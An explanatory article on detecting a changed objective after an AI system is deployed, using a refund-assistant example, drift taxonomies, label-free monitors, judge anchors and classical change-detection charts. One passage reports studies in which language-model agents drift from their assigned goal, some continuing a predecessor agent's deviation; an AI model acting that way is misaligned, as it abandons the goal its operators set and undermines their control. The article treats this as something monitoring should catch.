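# Detecting that the objective has changed after an AI system is deployed

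## What it means for the objective to change

People who deploy an AI system have a criterion for success. A spam filter should stop junk and let real mail through, and a triage tool should move the sickest patients to the front. The criterion can change while the system is running, for example when users come to want something else, a company rewrites its policy, or a regulator redefines a term. The system keeps working towards the old criterion until somebody notices. The change is hard to notice because the figures people watch also move for other reasons, such as different requests coming in or the same answers leading to different results. Statisticians, econometricians and machine-learning researchers have all built methods for detecting a change in a stream of data, but these methods differ in which kinds of change they can distinguish.

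### A refund assistant

An online shop's AI assistant might answer 10,000 refund requests a day. Reviewers pick 100 of the day's cases at random and judge each one a success or a failure. At first, a case is a success if the assistant's first reply closes it. Later, the shop wants customers not to have to come back.

Companies do make this kind of switch. In *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution*, Knight (2026) reported two industry analysts' view that customer-service AI has focused too heavily on containment and deflection, roughly the share of contacts that a machine finishes alone or steers away from staff. They want companies to ask whether the customer's problem was solved. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that this had lowered quality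 (Fortune, 2025). By September, he acknowledged that the company may have gone too far (Reuters, *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025). Anyone monitoring the system has a new rule for telling good results from bad, whether Klarna's aims changed or, as one could argue, it only learned how badly its old measure served them.

Write x for the request, a for the assistant's reply and o for what follows: the ticket closes or stays open, the money arrives, the customer writes again or doesn't. The verdict on a case is then

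s = g(x, a, o)

where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and g is the criterion. The shop's old g depends on whether the ticket closed at the first reply, its new g on whether the customer returned.

### Three causes, one falling number

Suppose 85 of the 100 judged cases normally succeed, and the number drops to 70. At least three different events could cause that drop.

A fall in the average success rate could come from input drift, a change in which requests arrive. For example, an assistant might succeed on 95% of routine requests, which make up 80% of the total, and on 45% of requests about disputed deliveries, which make up the other 20%. Its average success rate is then 85%. If a new courier starts losing parcels and disputed deliveries rise to half of all requests, the average falls to 70%, even though the assistant does as well as before on each kind of request.

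The change could also be outcome drift, where the same reply to the same request leads to a different result. For example, the shop's bank starts rejecting refunds to expired cards, so more tickets stay open after a reply that used to close them.

Alternatively, the criterion has changed. In 20 of the 85 cases that closed on the first reply, the customer wrote again later. In 5 of the 15 that stayed open, the assistant settled the case with a follow-up message before the customer had to ask. Under the new rule, those 20 cases become failures and those 5 become successes, which leaves 65 + 5 = 70 successes. The rate fell by only 15 points although 25 verdicts changed, because the changes partly cancelled out. If equal numbers had changed in each direction, the rate would have stayed the same.

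Real monitoring data contain the same ambiguity. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked a quality index for an agent in production and found its largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, seven weeks after the last recorded production update. That update may have taken several batches to show its full effect, someone may have changed the live system without logging it, or the population being interviewed may have shifted. The change log could not show which of these happened, and although the analysis had only fourteen data points, more measurements of the same index would not have shown it either.

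### What "concept shift" runs together

Machine learning has a standard vocabulary for these events, and it draws the line in an awkward place. Researchers write y for the correct label of an input x. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, use covariate shift for a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), that leaves p(y|x) alone, and concept shift for a change in the relation between x and y. Covariate shift is input drift. Concept shift is a mixture, as one can see by treating the verdict s as the label and writing out the chance of success for a given request:

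P(s = 1 | x) = Σ π(a | x) · q(o | x, a) · g(x, a, o)

The sum runs over all replies and outcomes, where π is the probability that the assistant gives reply a, and q is the probability that outcome o follows. The bank's new policy changes q, and the shop's new rule changes g. Both change the left-hand side, which is the only part of the equation that appears in the standard definition.

Published examples of concept drift mix changes in the criterion with other kinds of change. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes a reader of property news who is looking for a flat. If the news site's editor changes, the articles read differently but the same ones stay relevant. If the reader buys a house and starts planning holidays, articles on holiday homes become relevant and articles on dwellings stop being relevant. Gama and colleagues call this second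 case "real concept drift", and it is purely a criterion change because only the reader's wishes have changed. Yet their example of a sudden drift is a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently, which changes nobody's wishes. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists new medical guidelines as a cause of concept drift alongside changes in clinical practice and in how common an outcome is. A new guideline can redefine the right answer for a patient, whereas a change in how common an outcome is concerns what happens to patients.

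*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise test by distinguishing "virtual" drift, where every past case keeps its label, from "real" drift, where the same case may get a different one. To detect a changed criterion, the comparison must also hold the outcome fixed, because a request from a customer with an expired card gets a different label once the bank changes its policy, even if the criterion stays the same. A criterion has changed when the same input, response and outcome would now earn a different verdict.

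Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, routinely separates changes in rewards from changes in dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions, because its models have a component for each. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews work where only the rewards change separately from work where only the dynamics change. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, also list changes in reward or preference separately from changes in dynamics. Researchers in this field often build the environment themselves, so they can hold one component fixed, which the refund shop can't do.

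*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses "criterion drift" for changes that a learning algorithm causes through its own choices, not for a new standard of success.

### Why the cause decides the response

After input drift, what the shop has already learned is still correct, but it covers some inputs better than others. Cossu and colleagues distinguish drift toward inputs that are rare in the system's past data from drift toward inputs that are absent from it. If disputed deliveries become more common, the shop already has some in its records, so its engineers can reweight the data, counting those cases more heavily in training and evaluation. If the shop opens in a country with unfamiliar consumer law, they have to collect new data.

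Outcome drift makes older records of what happens after a reply misleading. Engineers should retrain on recent outcomes, but they can keep the old definition of success.

When the criterion changes, by contrast, the records of requests, replies and outcomes remain true, and only the verdicts on them are out of date. If the shop logged which customers came back, it can rescore its old cases; otherwise it must start recording that information now. Somebody also has to find out what is wanted, and collecting more closed tickets won't show that. Retraining on fresh outcomes under the old rule would do harm, since the assistant would get better at closing tickets for customers who then return. Run and Ding describe the same problem for learning agents, whose records of past successes become wrong demonstrations after a reward switch.

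### Announced or not, sudden or slow, for everyone or for some

If the shop's managers write a memo and edit the assistant's instructions, nobody has to infer the change from data, though the assistant may still fail to act on the new instructions. Many changes are unannounced. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people revise their criteria while grading a language model's outputs, an effect it calls criteria drift. The criteria depended partly on the outputs that people saw, so replacing the model can change what its users count as good. This complicates the three-way distinction, because one event can cause another even though they are defined separately.

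Some cases fall between the memo and complete silence. Run and Ding distinguish changes that show up after several interactions from changes whose evidence arrives late or fits several explanations equally well. They label an unannounced reward switch "reward/abrupt/partial", which describes what changed, how it unfolded, and how visible it was. The refund shop's overnight, unannounced switch fits that label.

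The pace of change matters because many detectors assume the change is abrupt. In Gama and colleagues' terms, a gradual change alternates between old and new for a while, as when some of the shop's reviewers have adopted the new rule and others haven't. An incremental change passes through intermediate stages, as when the shop first minds if a customer returns within a day, then within a week, then within a month. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes incremental drift as having no distinct before and after, so there is no single moment for a detector to find. Criteria can also recur. A shop might put speed first every January, when the Christmas returns come in, and go back to its usual rule in February.

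A criterion may change for only part of the input space, which Cossu and colleagues call the influence zone. If the new rule applies only to business customers, and they make up 5% of requests, about 5 of each day's 100 judgements bear on it. A 15-point fall among them lowers the overall rate by 0.75 points, while chance alone typically moves a rate based on 100 cases by three or four points from day to day. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same dilution in an experiment where quality dropped mildly on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even with an expensive, trusted judge scoring 30% of cases, but separate monitors for each topic did. Li's experiment changed the system's quality rather than the criterion, but averaging dilutes both in the same way.

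### Who is in a position to notice

The assistant and its overseers have different evidence. The assistant handles all 10,000 requests and has its own replies. It may see a follow-up if the customer answers in the same thread, but a customer who returns two weeks later probably opens a new ticket, and the reviewers' verdicts normally go to a dashboard instead of to the assistant. A run of complaints about having to write twice would hint at what customers want, but the shop's policy may be different. The volume of requests doesn't make up for the missing verdicts either, because, as Cobb and Van Looveren point out, inputs alone cannot identify a change purely in p(y|x).

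The overseers see far fewer cases, but they see verdicts, read policy documents, and can ask each other what the shop is trying to achieve. That advantage shrinks if they hand the judging to another language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations, kept each conversation and answer fixed, and reversed the meaning of the scoring criterion. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict reversed as expected in 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so errors in them may explain some of the failures, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. With a judge like that, the shop could rewrite its rule and see little change in the success rate.

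### Two events that look like a changed criterion

A metric can stop measuring what it used to measure. For example, if new ticketing software closes every ticket automatically after a day, "closed" takes on a new meaning that no one chose. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (2026) points out that replacing a software component can change what a counter measures, while revising a policy can change the diagnosis without changing how the software runs. Automated judges add another risk because a vendor can update the underlying model without notice. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring framework for search and recommendation systems, therefore records the judge's identity with every run.

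Li's remedy is to use anchors, which are old cases with fixed human labels that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. A worse product cannot affect those cases, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. In Li's tests, this method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs with a silent version update and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt. But a company would also use a stricter scoring prompt to put a new criterion into force. The anchor scores can show that the scoring changed, but someone still has to find out whether anyone with authority intended the change. If the shop's wishes change and nobody edits the prompt, the anchor scores stay the same.

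Human judges make it even harder to tell a fault in the judging from a change in the criterion. Health researchers call it response shift when a change in patients' self-reports is not fully explained by a change in the thing being measured. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a person who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. Patients may also come to weigh parts of their lives differently, or to understand "health" in a new way. Whether such a shift is a fault or a criterion change depends on whose standard the system is supposed to meet. A reviewer who grows lenient is misapplying the shop's rule, but a customer who no longer minds waiting has changed what counts as success, at least if the shop's aim is to satisfy customers.

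A system's own working goal can also change while the assigned criterion stays the same, which can look like a change in the objective. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave language-model agents the task of maximising profit in a simulated stock market and pressed them to favour low emissions instead. Nearly all the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, kept to the assigned goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already strayed, several continued as it had. The earlier *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift found that every agent it tested strayed more after working longer on a subsidiary goal. In the formula above, this is a change in π. If the refund assistant drifts into rejecting valid claims, the shop needs to repair the assistant, and investigating what customers now want would be wasted effort.

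### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A monitor is any procedure that reads data from the running system and raises an alarm when the data indicate a change. The change point is the moment the change actually happens. If the shop's criterion changes on 1 March and the alarm comes on 9 March, the detection delay is eight days. The delay can also be measured as 800 judgements, or as 80,000 requests answered under the old rule.

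An alarm on 20 February would have been false, and acting on it would have meant rewriting the assistant's instructions for a change that had not happened. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, so a longer one is better. The monitor has missed the change if it never raises an alarm, or raises one only after the January rule has lapsed.

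These errors trade off against each other, because a more sensitive monitor reacts sooner to a real change but also reacts more often to noise. Li compared detectors on the same stream of anchor scores. A common industry practice, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent data whenever a new score arrives, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed, and 16 of its 60 detections came before the change point. A classical detector, Page–Hinkley, stayed within its false-alarm limit but caught one real change in the judge only 8% of the time. The ordinary test fails when repeated because its error rate holds only for a single look at the data. A test whose guarantee holds for any number of looks is called anytime-valid.

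The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the consequences of each one. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that identifies skin lesions, where every alarm needs a manual response. They want practitioners to be able to set the false-alarm rate exactly, because a detector that runs far below the permitted rate is less able to catch real changes. For the refund shop, some of the delay comes from the new criterion itself. The shop knows at once whether the first reply closed a ticket, but it must wait to learn whether the customer stays away. If it allows 14 days, the assistant will have answered another 140,000 requests before reviewers can settle the first day's successes under the new rule.

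## What inputs, outcomes and judgements can reveal

When the criterion changes, the refund shop cannot make up for missing verdicts by collecting more requests and replies. Better software won't help either, because the obstacle is logical.

### Two shops with the same records

Suppose two copies of the shop receive the same requests, and the same assistant gives the same replies in both. On 1 March, the second shop's managers switch from the old rule to the new one without telling anybody, while the first shop's managers keep the old rule. If the first reply to a later request closes the ticket and the customer writes again a week later, the case is a success under the first shop's old rule but a failure under the second shop's new one.

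A monitor that reads only requests and replies receives the same data in both shops, so it is as likely to raise a false alarm in the first as to detect the change in the second. If it raises a false alarm 5% of the time, it also detects the change 5% of the time, however many requests it collects.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a general form of the argument. Let δ be the total variation distance between the inputs before and after the change, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's detection rate and its rate of correctly staying silent. For a monitor that uses only scores computed from the inputs,

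balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

If δ is 0.2, no such monitor can exceed 60% accuracy, and if δ is 0, none can do better than chance. The proof uses the classical result that the distance between two distributions limits how well any test can tell them apart, and the fact that processing data cannot increase that distance. The bound also applies to monitors that accumulate evidence over time, as long as δ measures the change in the whole sequence of inputs.

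Two experiments agree with the theory. Sanderink pooled a model's uncertainty scores over 10,000 images. When the images changed, the pooled score separated changed from unchanged data with an AUROC of 0.955, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When only the correct labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, flipped the recorded result, repaid or defaulted, for up to 25% of 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. Four monitors of loan data and model scores gave the same readings as before in all ten years. Changing the labels could not have affected either result, because the monitors never read them, so these results check the software more than they test the theory. The unaltered loan data are more informative, because all four monitors exceeded their alarm thresholds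 every year from 2012 to 2018 as borrowers and lending standards changed, and a lender could have had those alarms without learning whether the labels had changed.

Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several models might expose changes that the inputs don't show. This doesn't work if the models stay fixed, because each gives the same input the same answer as before, and Sanderink's bound covers this case explicitly. Retraining one of the models on recent verdicts could make disagreement informative, but the information would then come from the verdicts.

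Recorded outcomes are not enough either. Sanderink proposes monitoring realised outcomes, which works in that study because the model ranks stocks and their later returns show whether the ranking was right. But in the two refund shops, the same tickets close and the same customers write again. A complete log of requests, replies and outcomes would be identical for both shops, so the change cannot be detected until someone judges a case.

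In practice, the inputs often change along with the correct answers. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) notes that label-free methods can detect a change in the answers when this happens, and according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), such methods rely on it happening often. If the shop introduced its new rule during an advertising campaign that brought in different customers, an input monitor might raise an alarm on the right day, but the campaign alone would have triggered it. Inputs are more useful when the people whose wishes count also write the requests. For example, the property reader's searches for holiday homes would hint at the new criterion, although someone else using the same account could have made them.

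### What label-free methods assume

Researchers can estimate accuracy without new labels, sometimes very well, by assuming that certain things have stayed the same. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier this way is possible only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions together leave a single possible p(y|x). Different assumptions can lead to different accuracy estimates from the same data.

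Suppose the refund shop has a fraud filter that accepts claims with a tracking number and rejects the rest. Half of past claims were genuine. A tracking number appeared in 90% of the genuine claims and 40% of the fraudulent ones, so the filter was right 75% of the time. Now the share of claims with a tracking number rises from 65% to 80%, and nobody has checked whether the new claims are genuine.

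If we assume label shift, the proportion of genuine claims may have changed, but genuine claims look as they did before, and so do fraudulent ones. Genuine claims must then have risen to 80% of the total, and the filter is right 84% of the time. If we instead assume covariate shift, a claim with a number is as likely to be genuine as before, and so is a claim without one. The filter's accuracy has then fallen to about 73%. We cannot tell from the unlabelled claims which assumption is correct.

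Neither the covariate shift assumption nor the label shift assumption allows for a new criterion. If the shop stops counting claims as genuine when the parcel was only a day late, the correct answer changes for some claims, which violates covariate shift. The claims that still count as genuine generally have different features from the original set, which violates label shift. Since the incoming claims look the same, a method that relies on either assumption would estimate that accuracy had not changed.

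The same problem affects methods that use a model's confidence. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it matches the model's known accuracy. They then estimate current accuracy as the share of new cases above the threshold. In their tests, this was two to four times more accurate than earlier methods. But a new criterion doesn't change the confidence scores, so the estimate for the refund assistant would stay at 85% while its true success rate fell to 70%.

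Other methods look for input drift that is likely to do harm. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced the Detectron, which trains extra classifiers to agree with the deployed model on its training data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new inputs. If they can disagree much more on the new inputs than on original data held out from training, the training data do not determine how the model should treat the new inputs. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one version detected a change of hospital from 10 unlabelled tissue images in 97% of trials. For a subtler difference between two collections of everyday photographs, it succeeded in 37% of trials with 10 images and 83% with 50.

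*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that doesn't need the training data after deployment and is meant to ignore harmless drift. With false alarms held below 10%, it detected the change in tissue images 89% of the time from 10 images and 99% from 50. On heart-disease records, the detection rate averaged 69% with 50 patients and varied widely between runs. The proof that links disagreement to worse performance assumes that the correct labelling rule is the same in training and deployment, and this assumption fails when the criterion changes.

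Label-free monitors can also distinguish some causes. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway's centreline. They put one monitor on the images and another on the system's outputs. A degraded sensor changes only the images, whereas a new airport changes both. The monitors raised the appropriate alarm after about 15 samples for the sensor and 22 for the new airport, and each had at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. But if the airport decided that aircraft should taxi two metres left of the line, the system's images and outputs would stay the same, so neither monitor would respond.

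### Why a lower success rate is ambiguous

Verdicts supply the missing information, but as in the example of the lost parcels, their average also moves with the mix of requests. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of requests are easy, its overall success rate is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

If hard requests become more common and make up 60% of the total, the rate is

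0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

The same ten-point drop could occur with the old mix if success fell to 85% on easy requests and 60% on hard ones.

A model's errors can also be a misleading sign of whether the objective has changed. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) notes that a change in the ratio of classes can change a model's errors even when the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. A change in that relation, called real drift, can go unnoticed if the model is too simple to fit the data well. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, calls the connection between errors and real drift "rather vague" and says it depends on the type of model.

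The simplest remedy is to stratify, which means calculating the success rate separately for easy and hard requests. If both rates have held steady, the change in the mix explains the drop. However, stratifying needs more judgements. With 100 judgements a day and the old mix, only about 20 concern hard requests, and a success rate based on so few cases typically varies by about ten points by chance. The shop would have to pool several weeks of judgements to measure a change of a few points.

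Real requests differ in too many ways to sort into a short list of strata. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) reweights the cases instead. It trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then gives more weight to cases that the classifier can't confidently place in either period. This produces a shared mix of inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. The paper then splits the drop in performance into three steps: from the old mix to the shared mix at the old success rates, from the old rates to the new rates on the shared mix, and from the shared mix to the new mix at the new rates.

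In the easy/hard example, the formula gives a shared mix of 64% easy and 36% hard requests. At the old success rates, the assistant would succeed on 86% of this mix. If only the mix of requests has changed, the three steps account for 4, 0 and 6 points of the drop. If only the success rates have changed, they account for 0, 10 and 0 points. The middle figure is the one to investigate as a possible criterion change.

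Cobb and Van Looveren propose building a similar adjustment into the monitor itself. Engineers specify a context, such as the time of day, and the monitor ignores differences that a change in context can explain.

### When old and new cases hardly overlap

Reweighting needs similar cases from both periods. If the shop closes its domestic business and starts selling abroad, few of its old requests will resemble the new ones. If 2% of new requests resemble old ones, only about two of each day's 100 verdicts are useful for the comparison.

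Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people have jobs, using only data from people aged 25 or under, and tested it on the general population. Their method attributed most of the lost accuracy to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and retraining with more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely contained too many young people, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

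A new criterion can be mistaken for input drift. If the shop previously had no foreign customers and its new rule applies only to them, the comparison on shared cases shows no change. The extra failures appear in the third step, and Cai and colleagues attribute failures in that step to the inputs.

Averages over the shared cases can also dilute a change that affects one group, such as the rule for business customers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more performance than an expert considers acceptable. It tests separately for changed inputs and for changed p(y|x). It calls a change in p(y|x) "outcome shift", but a change in the criterion would trigger that test too.

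### Outcome drift or a new criterion

Suppose the shop has ruled out a change in the mix of requests and finds that success on hard requests has fallen from 70% to 50%. The bank may have started rejecting refunds, so that fewer tickets close, or just as many tickets may close but reviewers now count some of them as failures because the customer came back. Both explanations produce the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts won't show which one is right.

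Credit-risk analysts face a similar problem when a model becomes worse at separating borrowers who repay from those who default. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes any remaining gap to degradation of the model. But if the bank had started counting a loan as in default after 60 days without payment instead of 90, the remaining gap would also include the effect of that change.

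An unrecorded variable can add to the gap too. In another of Cai and colleagues' tests, a model trained in West Virginia predicted employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. Their method attributed much of the loss to a change in p(y|x). The researchers had left education, which differs between the states, out of the model's inputs. When they included it, a new model trained in West Virginia reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

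Outcome records narrow the possibilities. If hard tickets close as often as before, the bank is a less likely explanation. The shop could also compare old and new cases with the same kind of request, reply and recorded outcome. If reviewers judged the new cases differently, the criterion may have changed. But they may have seen something the records leave out, such as an angrier tone in customers' messages, just as education was missing from the employment data.

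Judging the same stored cases again avoids this problem, for the same reason that Li's anchors do. The shop has to save each case with everything the reviewer saw, including whether the customer came back. If a January case gets a different verdict in March, the judging has changed, and the bank's new policy cannot be the reason. The shop's aims may still be the same.

The table shows what each change can alter when it happens alone and the assistant stays the same.

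| Change | Requests and replies | Outcomes of the same request and reply | Verdicts on new cases with similar requests | Verdicts on identical stored cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outcome drift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criterion change | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Complaints, overrides and other indirect signals

Companies often have evidence of dissatisfaction that costs less than formal reviews. Solozobov lists rejection rates and the volume of manual reviews among seven kinds of signal for monitoring without labels, but cites only "industry heuristics" for them. The loan experiment did not include them because they require a live system. Solozobov also reports that the payments company Stripe uses disputed payments as an early sign that a fraud model is getting worse. Neither example shows how quickly such signals would reveal a new criterion or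 how many false alarms they would cause. The case for using them is based mainly on how people come to produce each signal.

Customers complain only if they are unhappy and bother to say so. If 1,500 of the shop's 10,000 daily requests end badly and 4% of those customers complain, the shop receives 60 complaints. A more prominent complaint button might raise that 4% to 6%, which would produce 90 complaints even though customers were no less satisfied. Complaints also reflect the customers' criterion, so their number won't change if the managers adopt a new rule while customers want the same things as before.

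Overrides, where employees reverse the assistant's decision, are closer to the shop's own criterion. A cluster of overrides on one type of request could be the first sign of a new policy that nobody has given to the assistant. But an employee may also reverse a decision because of a phone call the assistant had no record of, and overrides can become rarer because staff are too busy to check.

Edits can show that people are dissatisfied and what they want instead. If employees keep adding a delivery date to the assistant's drafts, they probably want to save the customer from having to write again to ask for it. Some edits are only a matter of taste, though, and an employee in a hurry may send a poor draft unchanged.

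Retries, where a customer rephrases a question or asks for another answer, come quickly and in large numbers, but they are hard to interpret because the customer might be dissatisfied, curious, or dealing with a bad connection. Counting retries also leaves out customers who give up.

An appeal leads to an actual judgement, so the share of appeals that succeed shows how the current decision-maker judges disputed cases. The number of appeals, by contrast, depends on how easy they are to file. If a larger share of appeals against similar rejections succeeds, the standard may have become more generous. Appeals are less useful for detecting a stricter standard, because customers rarely appeal against a refund they should not have received.

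All of these signals can also change because of input drift or outcome drift. For example, complaints rise when more parcels are lost or when a bank rejects refunds. The signals are mainly useful for showing where to look. If overrides double for one kind of request, the shop can have stored cases of that kind judged again.

### Judgements that arrive late or only for some cases

Verdicts may take a long time to arrive. Solozobov gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. *STUDD* (2021), a paper on detecting drift without labels, adds that often only some labels ever arrive.

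Early outcomes can shorten the wait. Sanderink's stock model made forecasts over 20 trading days. A monitor that used stock returns from only part of that period raised alarms a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slower monitor that waited for complete results. The refund shop could count customers who come back within three days instead of waiting 14. This helps only if the shop already knows that customers coming back matters. It also assumes that they come back at their usual pace. A reminder email on the second day could bring the same people back sooner and make the service look worse.

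Delays can also distort the success rate. Under the new rule, a case fails as soon as the customer returns but succeeds only after 14 days without a return visit. Three days after a batch of requests, every settled case is a failure, so a dashboard of only settled cases would show a success rate of zero. The shop should compare batches after the same waiting time.

If reviewers judge only some cases, how they choose them affects the measured success rate. Suppose the assistant marks 500 of its 10,000 replies as uncertain, and reviewers judge 50 of those and 50 of the other 9,500. They find 20 successes in the first group and 44 in the second. The simple average is 64%, but weighting each group by its share of all replies gives about 86%. If the shop later moves more reviews to uncertain replies, the simple average will fall even if nothing else has changed.

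Weighting cannot help with cases that reviewers never judge. *Time to Retrain?* warns that methods that choose cases for labelling by a particular metric are vulnerable to changes in the data or the model. When the criterion changes, the assistant's confidence still reflects the old one. It may be most confident about quick replies that close a ticket but bring the customer back a week later, so reviewing only uncertain replies would miss the cases whose verdicts have changed. Reviewing some cases at random avoids this, except where the system's own decisions prevent an outcome from occurring. For example, a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

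## Control charts and sequential tests: how fast a change can be detected

Even with reviewers judging cases every day, the refund shop needs time to recognise a real change, because a sampled success rate also moves by chance. Statisticians have worked on this problem for about a century, at first for factories. Their methods take a stream of verdicts and raise an alarm when the success rate has probably changed. An alarm doesn't by itself show that the criterion changed. The shop can choose how often these methods raise false alarms, and mathematicians have proved that some of them detect changes as fast as any method can.

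In the examples below, the assistant normally succeeds on 90% of cases, and reviewers judge 100 cases a day.

### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for manufacturing. The chart separates common-cause variation, which a stable process produces all the time, from special-cause variation, which has a particular source worth looking for (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001, *Bristol, Shipman, and clinical governance*). The usual version raises an alarm when a measurement falls more than three standard deviations above or below the normal average.

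The shop could chart the number of successes among each day's 100 judged cases. The average is 90 and the standard deviation is 3, so limits set three standard deviations from the average are 81 and 99. If nothing changes, the count falls outside the limits about once in 500 days. If the success rate drops to 80%, the alarm comes after about two days on average.

A drop to 88% takes about 68 days to trigger an alarm, because the chart uses only one day's count at a time. Two weeks of counts in the mid-80s would be strong evidence of a change, but none of those days would raise an alarm by itself.

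### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald introduced a test that adds up evidence as it arrives. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its success rate is 90% or 80%. The test keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios. A failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, so each failure adds log 2, or 0.69, to the total (all logarithms here are natural). A success is eight-ninths as likely, so each success subtracts 0.12. The test stops when the total reaches an upper threshold, which favours 80%, or a lower threshold, which favours 90%.

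To keep both error rates near 5%, the shop would set the thresholds at about 2.9 and −2.9. The test would then need about 60 judgements on average if the true rate were 80%, and about 72 if it were 90%. A test that fixes its sample size in advance needs about 130. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same limits on its error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis, as *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes. The proof requires the observations to be independent and to come from the same distribution.

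Wald's test assumes that one hypothesis holds throughout, so it is poorly suited to a rate that changes midway. If the shop kept the total running, 1,000 judgements at the normal rate would bring it down to about −37. If the rate then fell to 80%, the shop would need more than 800 further judgements just to get the total back to zero.

### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which never lets the total fall below zero:

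W = max(0, W + log-likelihood ratio)

The W on the right is the value before the latest judgement. The chart raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. With the shop's numbers, about six successes cancel one failure. At a 90% success rate there are nine successes for each failure, so W keeps returning to zero. At 80% there are only four, so W rises.

A lower threshold brings both real and false alarms sooner. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a change too small to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but also caused a false alarm at observation 112.

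### Two other ways to use past data

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives less and less weight to older data. If x is today's success rate and z is the average so far, the new average is

z = λx + (1 − λ)z

With λ = 0.2, today's rate gets a weight of 20%, yesterday's gets 16%, and the day before's gets 12.8%. The chart raises an alarm when z moves outside its limits. The EWMA behaves like a Shewhart chart when λ is large and more like a CUSUM when λ is small. The user doesn't have to specify what the success rate will be after a change.

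The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the likelihood ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

R = (1 + R) × likelihood ratio

In the shop's case, the likelihood ratio is 2 for a failure and 8/9 for a success. If R starts at zero, a failure, a success and another failure would take it to 2, then 2.67, then 7.33. R adds up the evidence for every possible change point, while a CUSUM measures it only for the most likely one.

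### Textbook run lengths

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares three of these charts on individual measurements from a normal distribution whose usual mean and standard deviation are known. The CUSUM uses the standard settings for detecting a shift of one standard deviation, and the EWMA uses λ = 0.2. The first row of the table gives the average number of measurements before a false alarm, and the other rows give the average number needed to detect a shift.

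| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart, 3-sigma limits | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

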